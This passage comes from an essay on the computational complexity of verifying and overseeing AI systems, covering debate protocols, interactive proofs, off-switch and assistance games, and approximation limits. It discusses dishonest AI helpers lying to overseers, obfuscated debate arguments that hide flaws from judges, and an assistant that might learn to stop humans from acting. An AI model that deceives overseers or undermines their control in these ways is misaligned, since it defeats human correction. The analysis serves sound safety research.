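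Agarwal adds two barriers that don't depend on computing time, but they are less convincing. One is that two networks can compute the same function with different internal workings, and only one of them may be aligned. But the evidence comes from systems that behave alike in training and differently elsewhere. Networks that compute the same function would behave alike everywhere, because new conditions only change the inputs. If this barrier were real, it would also defeat verifiers with unlimited time, yet Agarwal says those can be both sound and general.

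The other barrier is that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, and the system might misbehave on the rest. This limits testing, but a verifier that can read the network's weights can cover infinitely many inputs at once by tracking ranges of values.

Some verification problems are undecidable. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can correctly answer a non-trivial question about program behaviour for every possible program. The theorem applies to transformers with unlimited precision or unlimited room to reason, because they can run any program. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) derives a similar three-way conflict from this theorem and others. For a single fixed, finite system, the question is decidable but can be PSPACE-hard.

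Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a self-modifying system will still be safe after its next change. An overseer can avoid having to make that prediction by refusing any change that arrives without a proof of safety, though she will also reject some safe ones.

### From "no general verifier" to "not solvable"

Großmann uses the theorems of Katz, Agarwal and Yao to argue that alignment is not solvable, and infers that no general procedure is likely to certify alignment across open-ended conditions of use. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results, that they do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify, and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions.

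These concessions matter more than the title suggests, because an overseer only needs a procedure that works for the system she is overseeing, and the developer may be able to choose a design that is easier to verify. The theorems neither show nor rule out that such a design exists for a system as broad as a chatbot.

Approximate alignment may be good enough. Großmann agrees that many applications don't need perfection, but argues that rare failures accumulate over millions of uses, that they can spread if AI systems copy themselves, and that competition may favour harmful behaviour. These are reasons to demand a lower failure rate, not further computational barriers. At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 failures a day, while a rate of 10⁻⁹ means one about every three years. Each tenfold reduction in the tolerated rate takes ten times as many tests, so the number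 of tests can become very large, but it doesn't grow exponentially.

Großmann also considers a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Any guarantee from such a system would be only as good as its world model and specification. This is a serious problem in an open environment, and a faster verifier would not solve it.

Applying a worst-case theorem to a single case is risky. Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, proves that deciding whether a set of ambiguous rules has a consistent reading is NP-complete. Young suggests that an AI that answers quickly can't have fully checked its reading of its rules. But a set of rules with 20 ambiguous terms, each with two meanings, has only about a million readings, which a laptop could check in seconds.

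### Help from an untrusted AI

An overseer might get help from an AI that can search much further than she can, even if she doesn't trust it. To prove that a policy is unsafe, the helper only has to name one bad input. Proving that a policy is safe is harder, and most researchers doubt that a short written proof always exists. The overseer can verify more through a conversation than from a written proof, because she can ask questions that the helper can't predict.

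Suppose a policy reads two facts, x and y, each 0 or 1, and is unsafe only when x = 1 and y = 0. The expression x(1 − y) is 1 for the unsafe input and 0 for the other three, so its total over all four inputs is the number of unsafe ones, which is 1. A dishonest helper claims that the total is 0, and the overseer questions it:

1. She asks for the total over both values of y, as a function of x. The correct answer is x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. That would expose the lie, so the helper sends a different straight line, such as the constant 0.
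2. She picks a random number for x, say 7. The helper's line gives a total of 0 there, but the correct total is 7.
3. She asks for the original expression as a function of y, with x = 7. The correct answer, 7(1 − y), has values at 0 and 1 that add up to 7, not 0. The helper has to send another wrong line, such as 0 again.
4. She picks a random number for y, say 3, and works out x(1 − y) herself. It is −14, while the helper's line gives 0, so she knows that the helper lied.

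Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the overseer misses a lie in a round only if she happens to pick the crossing point. If she chooses from a billion numbers, the helper's lie goes undetected at most twice in a billion attempts. For a policy that reads 100 facts, the conversation takes 100 rounds instead of 2¹⁰⁰ checks. More complicated formulas produce curves instead of lines, but these also cross at only a limited number of points.

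Computer scientists call such a conversation an interactive proof. In 1990, Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues, showed that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. The overseer does little computation, but an honest helper may still have to add up values for all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, proposes having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. For simplicity, it models the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. The judge can solve problems in P alone and problems in NP by checking a single AI's argument. If two AIs debate optimally for polynomially many rounds, the judge can solve any problem in PSPACE.

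A very short debate can settle whether a policy is perfectly safe. Alice claims that it is, Bob names an input on which it fails, and the judge runs the policy on that input. Longer debates can settle claims about very long computations. Suppose Alice says that a program that tried all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs would find no failures. She states what the program's memory would contain halfway through. Bob says which half contains an error, and Alice states the contents in the middle of that half. They repeat this until, after somewhat more than 100 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. This works if the program's memory is always small enough to write down, the restriction that defines PSPACE.

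The judge of a debate doesn't have to read much. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that any question a debate can decide can be debated so that the number of places the judge inspects grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a length of one million, the base-2 logarithm is about 20.

Optimal play is a much more demanding condition. If a policy fails on one input in 2¹⁰⁰ and Bob can't find that input, he has nothing to show the judge, and Alice wins with a false claim. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a post that compares debate with similar schemes, explicitly assumes that the human can reliably solve any problem in P, that the models can be arbitrarily powerful, and that training reaches the optimum. Without optimal play, debate covers only what the judge can check for herself, which limits it to NP again.

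One commenter on the post objects that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so the safety argument concerns debaters that will never exist. Another replies that knowing what the optimum would be is still useful, but doubts that P describes what human judges can do. A person can solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P.

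*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the requirement for unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the debater with the correct answer has a winning strategy that runs within a fixed time limit. This is more realistic, but it restricts debate to questions that an honest debater can settle in that time. A dishonest debater may also be able to present an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that nobody can locate. If finding the one bad input requires searching through 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, an honest Bob with a time limit will almost certainly miss it, just as random testing does.

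## When does a nearly optimal design avoid the hardness?

Most overseers would settle for a design worth 99% as much as the best one, and some for 90%, if a computer could find it quickly. Computers can do this for some NP-hard problems, but for others, finding a solution worth even 1% of the best is also NP-hard.

Theorists measure how close an algorithm comes to optimal by its approximation ratio, the fraction of the best achievable value that it guarantees on every instance. When the goal is to minimize a quantity, the ratio is instead the largest multiple of the minimum that the algorithm may return. Some hard problems have efficient algorithms with ratios arbitrarily close to 1. Unless P equals NP, others have a best ratio that no efficient algorithm can beat, and still others have no efficient algorithm that guarantees any fixed ratio. Oversight includes problems of all three kinds.

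| Problem | What a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Dividing a limited number of inspections among many agents | As close to the best value as desired |
| Splitting a network to cut the most links | About 87.8% of the maximum |
| Choosing what a person's signals should mean to an AI assistant | About 63% of the best value |
| Setting a standard of evidence | 50% of the best accuracy |
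| Inspecting the fewest points that touch every link | At most twice the minimum |
| Leaving the most points uninspected | No fixed fraction |
| Planning a one-round off-switch game | No fixed fraction |

### Rounding off small differences

Dividing inspections among agents is a knapsack problem, and knapsack problems are hard only when tiny differences in value matter. Suppose an overseer can choose among 100 audits, the most valuable is worth 1, and the budget covers any single audit. She rounds every value down to a multiple of 0.0001. Rounding 100 values loses at most 0.01 in total, and the best selection is worth at least 1, so she loses at most 1% of its value. The rounded values can add up to only about a million different totals. A computer can go through the audits one at a time and record the cheapest way to reach each total, which takes about 10⁸ steps. Reducing the error to one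 part in a million raises that to about 10¹² steps.

Rounding does nothing for maximum cut, where every link already counts as exactly 1.

### Why assistance games stop at 63%

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study assistance games that repeat over many rounds, with a shared reward between 0 and 1. In each round the human acts first, and the assistant responds after seeing her action but not what she wants. Her action may be useful in itself, but it is also her only way to show what she wants.

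Suppose she has two buttons and is equally likely to have any of six requests. The assistant has three possible responses. Response A satisfies requests 1 to 4, B satisfies 1, 3 and 5, and C satisfies 2, 4 and 6. If the buttons mean B and C, she can always get what she wants. If one button means A, the other can add only one more request, for a total of five out of six. This is the log problem with a fixed number of sets, and the aim is now to cover as many requests as possible. With 20 buttons and 20 responses, there are about 10²⁶ ways to assign responses to buttons.

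A good approximation is possible because extra responses bring diminishing returns. The human presses whichever button gets her the best response, so for any given preference, the value of a set of responses is the highest reward in it. Adding C to an empty set satisfies three requests, but adding it to a set that already contains A satisfies only one more. A function with diminishing returns is called submodular, which means that adding an item to a set never helps more than adding it to a subset of that set.

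The algorithm first solves an easier problem in which a button can have a mixture of meanings, such as half B and half C. It then picks one response for each button at random, using the shares in the mixture as probabilities. If two buttons each have a half share of the right response for some request, that request counts as fully satisfied in the easier problem. But the algorithm picks each button's response independently, so both buttons get a wrong one a quarter of the time, and the human gets what she wants only 75% of the time. With ten buttons that each have a one-tenth share, the figure is 65%. It keeps falling as the number of buttons grows, but never below 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

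No efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. In 1998, Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some k sets cover everything from collections in which no k sets cover much more than 63%. An algorithm with a better guarantee could be used to distinguish them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this to players who learn over many rounds, proving that no efficient learning algorithm can beat 63% in the long run unless RP = NP. RP is a class of problems that algorithms can solve quickly using random choices.

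As the players learn, their average shortfall from the 63% target shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth can take 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the human announce a new policy through a string of actions, 100 times as many are enough. The guarantee also assumes that the preferences don't depend on the players' actions. In one of the paper's games, with ten buttons and eleven possible preferences, preferences that do depend on them can limit the players to an average of 1/2, when the best fixed policy pair would have earned at least 10/11. The players then get at most 55% of the best, which is below the 63% guarantee.

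### Why maximum cut stops at 87.8%

The hard off-switch games of Garber and colleagues came from maximum cut, which has a better ratio. Tossing a coin for each point cuts half the links on average. In the 1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an algorithm that does much better. It has two steps:

1. Give each point an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions. A link between two points scores (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between their arrows. The score is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming, finds the arrows with the highest total score in polynomial time.
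2. Slice the space in half through the centre, in a random direction. The points whose arrows lie on one side form one group, and the rest form the other.

Any split of the network can be represented by arrows pointing in two opposite directions, so the highest total score is at least as large as the maximum cut. A random slice separates two arrows at an angle θ with probability θ/180°. At the worst angle, about 134°, a link scores 0.845 but is cut only 74.2% of the time, which gives the ratio of 0.742/0.845, or 0.878.

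In the triangle, the best arrows are 120° apart and the total score is 2.25. Every slice separates one arrow from the other two, so the algorithm always finds the maximum cut of 2. An overseer who didn't know the maximum could still tell from the score that a cut of 2 is at least 2/2.25, or 89%, of it.

For decades, nobody knew whether a cleverer algorithm could beat 87.8%. According to *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026), researchers proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 83/84 of the maximum, or 98.8%. Until this autumn, the best such limit was 16/17, or 94.1%, according to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026). A guarantee between 87.8% and 94.1% might still have been possible.

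The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, would close that gap. It concerns long lists of equations such as x − y = 4, in arithmetic that wraps around at some large number, as hours do on a clock. As the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz puts it in a talk abstract on Aaronson's blog, the conjecture is that even if some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies 1%. Khot and three colleagues showed in 2007 that if the conjecture is true, the Goemans-Williamson ratio is the best possible. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) explains that Prasad Raghavendra then extended this result to every constraint satisfaction problem, in which the aim is to satisfy as many of a list of small conditions as possible. For all of these problems, a semidefinite program followed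 by suitable random rounding would be optimal.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI model's proof of the conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a result, for many problems it is NP-hard to get even a slightly better approximation than semidefinite programming gives. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also includes a proof for maximum cut that doesn't rely on the conjecture. So unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum cut above 87.8%.

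In sparse networks, where no point has more than d links, Buhai and colleagues' algorithm improves the ratio by about 1/d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Now that the conjecture is a theorem, their proof shows that no efficient algorithm can do much better unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

### Off-switch games with no fixed ratio

An overseer can always get 87.8% of the best payoff in off-switch games that come from maximum cut, but not in every off-switch game, because other payoffs can make the problem much harder.

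Tan's *Inapproximability of Maximum Weighted Edge Biclique and Its Applications* (2007) studies the problem of choosing rows and columns of a table so that the entries where they cross have the largest possible sum. In an off-switch game, the human chooses which rows to approve and the AI chooses which columns to wait on, so Tan's hard tables also give hard off-switch games. In these games, the human and the AI again each see one point of a network, and all pairs of points are equally likely. Letting the action go ahead is worth +1 if they see the same point, 0 if they see two linked points, and −1 if they see two different points with no link.

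The players' best strategy is to pick a group of points that are all linked to one another and let the action go ahead only when each player sees a point in that group. Their total payoff over all pairs then equals the group's size. The AI gains nothing by acting without asking, because doing so at a given point has a positive total payoff only if that point is linked to every other point, and the best group already includes any such point. A good policy pair therefore gives a large fully linked group, so this game, like the inspection problem, cannot be efficiently approximated within any fixed ratio unless P equals NP.

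A solution to either maximum cut or Tan's problem is a set of rows and a set of columns, and the two games differ only in their payoffs. An overseer who wants to rely on an approximation algorithm needs to know which payoffs it covers.

### One choice, two measures of success

In the inspection problem of Saig and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the overseer measures the number of inspections or the gain. The overseer has to inspect a set of points that touches every link, and gains roughly the number of points left uninspected. Fewer inspections always mean a larger gain, so the same set is optimal by either measure, but the approximation guarantees for the two measures are very different.

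The simple algorithm for placing guards also works here, and it never uses more than twice the minimum number of points. It picks any link with neither end inspected, inspects both ends, and repeats until no such link is left. Any valid set must contain at least one end of each link the algorithm picked, so it has at least half as many points as the algorithm's set. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed factor below 2, unless P equals NP. The best previous result ruled out only factors below √2, or about 1.41.

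Now suppose the network has 100 points and the smallest valid set has 50. The algorithm can inspect all 100 and still meet its guarantee, but its gain is then 0, when the best possible gain is 50. This happens when the points form 50 separate linked pairs, because the algorithm inspects both points in each pair, though one would be enough.

If the smallest set has only 10 points, the algorithm inspects at most 20 and leaves at least 80 uninspected, which is 89% of the best possible gain of 90. The factor of 2 is therefore useful when a few inspections can deter all the cheating, but it guarantees no gain when half the points need inspecting.

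How close a reviewer can get to the best selection of logs also depends on the goal. A reviewer with time for a fixed number of logs can repeatedly add the log that covers the most new incidents, and will cover at least 63% as many incidents as the best selection of that size. If the reviewer has to cover every incident, the same procedure may take up to about 7.5 times the minimum number of logs when there are 1,000 incidents.

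### Close to the best average, but not safe

Some algorithms guarantee a result that falls short of the best by at most a fixed amount, called the additive error. This error is usually measured relative to the full range of payoffs. In oversight, that range can be very wide because the worst outcome can be a disaster.

Garber and colleagues build an off-switch game from a network. With 100 points in the network, letting the action go ahead has a payoff of −100,000,000 if the players see the same point and 10,000 if they see linked points. Dividing all payoffs by 100 million turns these into −1 and 0.0001. A cut of 100 points has at most 50 × 50 = 2,500 links, so the best expected payoff is at most 2,500/100,000,000 = 0.000025. Permanent shutdown has a payoff of 0. An additive error of 0.01 is 400 times the largest possible gain, so an algorithm with that error can't distinguish the best policy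 from permanent shutdown.

It can also return a policy under which the AI always acts and never asks. The players see the same point 1% of the time, and those cases lower the AI's expected payoff by 0.01. The AI also collects the payoff from every linked pair, which is at least as much as the best policy earns. Its expected payoff is therefore within 0.01 of the best, even though the worst outcome happens 1% of the time. Every possible policy pair in this game is within 0.01 of the best.

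Raising the penalty for a disaster doesn't help if the error grows with it. If the worst payoff is −1,000 and the algorithm's error is 1% of that, or 10, the error again permits a 1% chance of disaster. An overseer who can accept only one chance in a million needs an error of about a millionth of the worst payoff. That may be practical for a knapsack problem. But the coarsening algorithm of Bedaywi and colleagues has a bound on message length that grows with the inverse square of the error, so reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.000001 multiplies the bound by 100 million.

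Another weakness of ratios is that they depend on where zero is. The 63% guarantee for assistance games applies only to rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose success is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −100. To fit this range, the overseer can add 100 to each reward and divide by 101. Doing nothing then scores 0.99, and constant success scores 1. But 63.2% of the best score is 0.632, or an average of −36 on the original scale. The guarantee would therefore allow a disaster in more than a third of all rounds, even though switching the assistant off would prevent them all.

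An approximation ratio is much more useful when permanent shutdown has a payoff of zero. In the game from maximum cut, a single identical pair lowers the payoff by more than all the linked pairs could raise it, so any policy pair with a positive expected payoff avoids the disaster completely. A policy pair with 87.8% of the best payoff is therefore safe as well as nearly optimal. More generally, if a disaster has a payoff of −L and no other outcome has a payoff above G, a policy that does better than shutdown on average has less than a G/L chance of disaster. If L is 1,000 times G, that chance is less than 0.1%. This limit is only as reliable as the number the overseer puts on L.

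An average score can also hide which requests fail. In the two-button game, a policy that satisfies five of the six requests scores 83%, but a human who wants the sixth thing never gets it. If the sixth request is "stop", 83% is a poor measure of how well the policy works.

### Limiting the chance of disaster separately

An overseer can avoid these problems by keeping the limit on disasters separate from the value she wants to maximise. She first rules out every design whose probability of disaster is above the limit, then looks for a nearly optimal design among the rest. For this to work, the algorithm must guarantee that the chosen design respects the limit or exceeds it by no more than a stated amount. It must also guarantee that the design's value is a decent fraction of the best value any permitted design achieves, with both values measured relative to shutdown.

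If shutdown is harmless, at least one permitted design is always easy to find. Hardness then makes the AI less useful, but not more dangerous. In the games from maximum cut, the loss is at most 12.2% of the best payoff. In the games from Tan's tables, where going ahead on two unlinked points is a disaster, the overseer may have to accept a small fraction of the payoff a safe policy could achieve.

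This doesn't work for an AI that runs a power grid or a ventilator, because switching it off may itself be disastrous. It also doesn't work when every acceptable design is hard to find. In the colouring game of Bedaywi and colleagues, for example, it can be NP-hard to find a protocol that is short enough and never fails, even when one exists. Those requirements leave no slack to make the search easier, so the overseer has to allow either longer messages or some mistakes.

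## What makes ordinary instances easier than the worst case?

The hardness proofs concern only the worst case, so an overseer who can't accept a worse design or a higher risk may still have an easy instance to solve. To explain when instances are easy, theorists look for one feature of the input that causes all the difficulty, add random noise to the worst instances, or assume that instances come from a known distribution.

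### Confining the cost to one small number

Parameterised complexity measures running time by some feature of the input other than its size, expressed as a number k called the parameter, as Lampis (2026) explains in *k-Sum Hardness Implies tw-SETH*. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps bounded by f(k) times a polynomial in the input size. The function f depends only on k, though it may grow exponentially.

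A standard example is placing k guards at road junctions so that every road has a guard at one or both ends. A search can pick any unwatched road, try a guard at each of its two ends, and in each case move on to another unwatched road. Every choice uses up a guard, so the search has at most 2ᵏ branches. For twenty guards that is about a million, however many junctions the network has.

Some small parameters help less than others. The obvious way to find k points that are all linked to one another is to try every group of k, but a network of 1,000 points has about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that no algorithm could do fundamentally better, because the exponent of n, the number of points, had to grow in proportion to k. The hypothesis was refuted in October, so that argument no longer holds, but Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation*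 (2026) points out that its conclusion may still be true.

Another common parameter is treewidth, which measures how much a network resembles a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and a network in which all n points are linked has treewidth n − 1. The standard algorithm for 3-SAT takes about 2ᵗ steps times a polynomial, where t is the treewidth of the network that links variables in the same clause. Lampis shows that this algorithm is optimal if the best known algorithm for k-SUM, the problem of finding k numbers in a list that add up to zero, is also optimal. Maximum cut has a similar algorithm, so off-switch games built from tree-like networks are easy to solve.

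These are still worst-case guarantees, because they hold for every instance with a small parameter, even one that an opponent designed. But they don't show that the parameter is small in practice, and f(k) may be enormous even for k = 5.

### Deferral when the human sees few things

In the one-round off-switch game, a useful parameter is h, the number of distinct things the human might observe. Garber and colleagues note that the AI's best response to a fixed human rule takes polynomial time to compute. This gives an exact algorithm for the whole game.

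For each human observation x and AI observation y, let T(x, y) be the probability of that pair times the average gain from letting the action go ahead instead of shutting down. Now fix the human's rule, meaning the set of observations on which she approves. When the AI sees y, its three options add the following amounts to the expected payoff:

- Acting adds T(x, y) for every x.
- Waiting adds T(x, y) only for those x on which she approves.
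- Shutting down adds 0.

The AI's choice at one observation doesn't affect the payoff at any other, so the planner can take the largest of the three amounts for each y and add them up. If the AI has m observations, this takes about h × m steps for each of the human's 2ʰ rules, so finding the exact optimum takes about 2ʰ × h × m steps. In the File Deletion Game, the planner checks four rules instead of 36 policy pairs.

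| Human approves on | Best reply to legacy code | Best reply to modern code | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | Act (1/2) | Anything (0) | 1/2 |
| Version 1.0 only | Wait (3/4) | Act or shut down (0) | 3/4 |
| Version 2.0 only | Act (1/2) | Wait (5/4) | 7/4 |
| Both versions | Act or wait (1/2) | Anything (0) | 1/2 |

An approval screen that shows one of five risk levels and one of four types of action has twenty possible displays, which gives about a million possible approval rules. If the AI has 1,000 possible observations, a computer that does a billion steps a second can check every rule in about 20 seconds. Adding one yes-or-no field doubles the displays to forty and raises the time to more than a year. With two hundred displays, there are about 10⁶⁰ rules, too many to check this way.

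Repeated decisions quickly make h large, because the human's rule can depend on everything she has seen so far. If she sees one of two things at each of ten steps, she has 2,046 possible histories to plan for.

Two hundred displays may be manageable if they differ in only a few ways. Suppose the human sees which of 200 machines some code will run on, and the AI independently sees evidence about whether the code works. Let b(x) be the benefit of running working code on machine x, and c(x) the harm from running faulty code there. For any AI rule, let p be the probability that the AI asks for approval and the code works, and q the probability that it asks and the code is faulty. The human should approve on machine x if b(x)p is greater than c(x)q, or equivalently if b(x)/c(x) is greater than q/p. She can therefore rank the machines by b(x)/c(x) and approve on those above a cut-off, which leaves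 201 rules to consider instead of 2²⁰⁰.

In this example the table T has rank 2, meaning every row is a combination of the same two basic rows. A table with 200 rows and rank 3 leaves at most about 40,000 rules to check, and one with rank 5 leaves at most about 130 million. The games built from maximum cut have no such shortcut, because the huge penalties for identical pairs give their tables full rank.

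### Adding noise to the worst case

The simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming, moves from corner to corner of the region of allowed solutions until it reaches the best one. In practice the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, but in 1972 researchers constructed instances on which it grows exponentially. Spielman and Teng's *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* explains the difference by adding a little random noise to every input. An algorithm's smoothed complexity is its average running time over the noise, for the starting input that makes this average largest. Noise almost always turns a slow instance into a fast one if the instances around it are all fast, but it doesn't help if they are all slow too.

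Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best bound on the method's number of moves is now proportional to σ^(−1/2) × d^(11/4) × (log n)^(7/4), where d is the number of variables, n the number of constraints and σ the size of the noise. Making the noise a hundred times smaller therefore raises the bound only tenfold.

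According to *Smoothed Analysis of the Art Gallery Problem* (2018), a problem made up of yes-or-no choices has polynomial smoothed complexity exactly when some algorithm solves it in pseudopolynomial time, meaning time polynomial in the numbers themselves rather than in how many digits they have. The knapsack problem of choosing audits has such an algorithm, because a computer can list the cheapest way to reach each total value. Its instances are hard only when vast numbers of combinations have almost the same value, and noise separates those values.

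Maximum cut fails the test. If noise changes the value of each link by up to 1%, the best split for the changed values still cuts at least 98% of the maximum number of links in the original network. A fast exact algorithm for the noisy problem would therefore beat the 87.8% limit on approximation, which is impossible unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. The same argument applies to leaving the most points uninspected. Noise does help a simple local search for maximum cut finish quickly, but the search stops at any split that moving a single point can't improve, and that split may not be the best one.

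An algorithm can stay slow on some instances after small changes to them, even when the problem itself is easy. Planning is in P when everyone sees the full state, as in the Oversight Game. Howard's policy iteration, a classic planning method, repeatedly switches to the action that looks best in each state. *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (Christ and Yannakakis, 2022) constructs instances on which the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial, even after any sufficiently small change to the rewards and probabilities. A planner can avoid this by using linear programming instead.

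Bach and colleagues doubt that smoothed analysis explains even the simplex method. In most practical linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries are nonzero, but smoothed analysis adds noise that makes all of them nonzero. If the noise changes only the nonzero entries, one version of the simplex method still takes exponential time on some instances. Smoothed analysis also gives better guarantees for noisier data, although the advice in software manuals is to enter data as precisely as possible. Real entries can also depend on one another, and independent noise destroys those dependencies. In one well-known test problem, random changes of 0.1% to the entries of a constraint made the original solution violate it by 150% on average.

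Oversight problems also depend on some events having zero probability. In the colouring game of Bedaywi and colleagues, Alice and Bob never see two different, unlinked points. Noise would make such pairs possible and so change the overseer's problem.

### Fixing a distribution

Average-case complexity measures how hard a problem is when instances come from a fixed distribution. The best-studied case is random 3-SAT, where a program picks m clauses at random over n variables. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ. With 100 variables, this number is about 3 × 10¹⁸ for 200 clauses and about 0.00002 for 600 clauses, so hardly any 600-clause formula is satisfiable.

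The change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable happens abruptly at about 4.267 clauses per variable, according to *Asymptotic Exceptional Steady States in Dissipative Dynamics* (2025). For 100 variables, that is about 427 clauses. The expected number of solutions is then still about 200,000, but a few formulas with very many solutions account for most of that average. The 4.267 figure comes from non-rigorous calculations in statistical physics. The proved bounds in *The Satisfiability Threshold for Non-Uniform Random 2-SAT* (2019) place the threshold between 3.52 and 4.4898.

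The hardest random formulas cluster around this threshold. *The Satisfiability Threshold for a Seemingly Intractable Random Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (2012) credits this discovery to Bart Selman and colleagues. Well below the threshold, formulas have so many solutions that a search soon finds one. Well above it, a search meets contradictions early and can abandon most branches. Near the threshold, a search may set most of the variables before a mistake shows up. Researchers who want difficult test cases for new algorithms therefore generate formulas at this ratio.

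Random instances can also be easier to approximate than the worst case. Consider a network of 1,000 points in which a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked. Splitting the points into two groups at random cuts about 125,000 links, and almost certainly no split cuts more than about 134,400. The random split therefore achieves at least about 93% of the maximum, which is better than the 87.8% that the best efficient algorithm can guarantee on every network.

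Results like these are weak evidence about instances from a different source. Researchers proved decades ago that the simplex method is fast on average for random linear programs, but Bach and colleagues point out that practical linear programs have a very different structure. Nobody has a comparable model of typical oversight problems. Even if the assumed distribution were correct, some instances could still be hard, as long as they were rare.

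### When observations or actions reveal enough

Planning with partial information is easier if the observations reveal enough about the hidden state. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) studies a single agent for which any two different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different observations. New observations then make old ones redundant, so a nearly optimal policy needs only a short recent history and can be found in quasipolynomial time, where the exponent grows with a power of the logarithm of the input size. For an input of size n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, which is still impractical but far below 2ⁿ, which is about 10³⁰¹.

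A component that is either sound or faulty meets this condition if a test identifies its state 90% of the time. If a system has ten possible states, a dashboard that shows only red, amber or green fails the condition, because some different beliefs about the state predict exactly the same colours. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, obtain a similar result from a weaker condition that is easy to check. Both results are for one agent, so they don't cover a human and an AI who each know something different.

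Sometimes a single action reveals everything that matters. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. After two blocks, shape A needs two more at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Only the person knows which shape she wants. She places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

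Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 20% and assumes that the person works as if she were alone. Placing a block at the side is her only good move for A but one of two good moves for B, so after seeing it, the robot raises the probability of A only to 1/3. The robot then puts its block on top and builds B, and a person who wants A can't prevent this.

If both players think about how the other will interpret a move, "side" can mean A and "top" can mean B. Signaling this way doesn't make the result worse, because the person who wants B can place the top block herself and leave the side to the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable if every goal has its own signal and no signal makes the result worse. Solving such a game exactly is as easy as if the robot knew the goal. Their algorithm first checks whether a game has this property, in time proportional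 to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. A game with more goals than human actions can't have the property.

### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) studies a game with far more possible goals than actions. A human and an AI assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the human sees the house plan, which is the goal. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans and over 20,000 possible actions, while earlier work on assistance games had considered fewer than 20 goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

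The researchers first trained a model of the human to imitate recordings of people building houses. They kept this model fixed and tried to train an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if they lead to higher rewards. But the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the plan usually places blocks wrongly at first. The rewards were also noisy, because they depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's.

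One attempted fix, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the human from acting so that it can take those actions itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network takes the history of the game as input, outputs promising actions, and predicts future reward, the block at each position in the plan, and the human's next action. The search uses the last two predictions to simulate what might happen after each move. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the actual outcomes.

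The next table shows the results with the simulated human on houses that the assistant had not seen in training.

| Assistant | Human actions | House completed | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 71% | None |
| First PPO version | 203 | 72% | 0% |
| Best PPO version | 191 | 74% | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 80% | 27% |

After training, the network did just as well without the search. In a separate test, removing its memory made the assistant useless.

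The game is easier than its 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans make it look. The reward is a sum over blocks, so to decide whether to place a block at a position, the assistant only needs the probability that the block belongs there. The network therefore predicts 11,000 probabilities, ten for each of 1,100 positions, instead of one for each plan. Regular features of houses, such as walls and roofs, also make the predictions easier.

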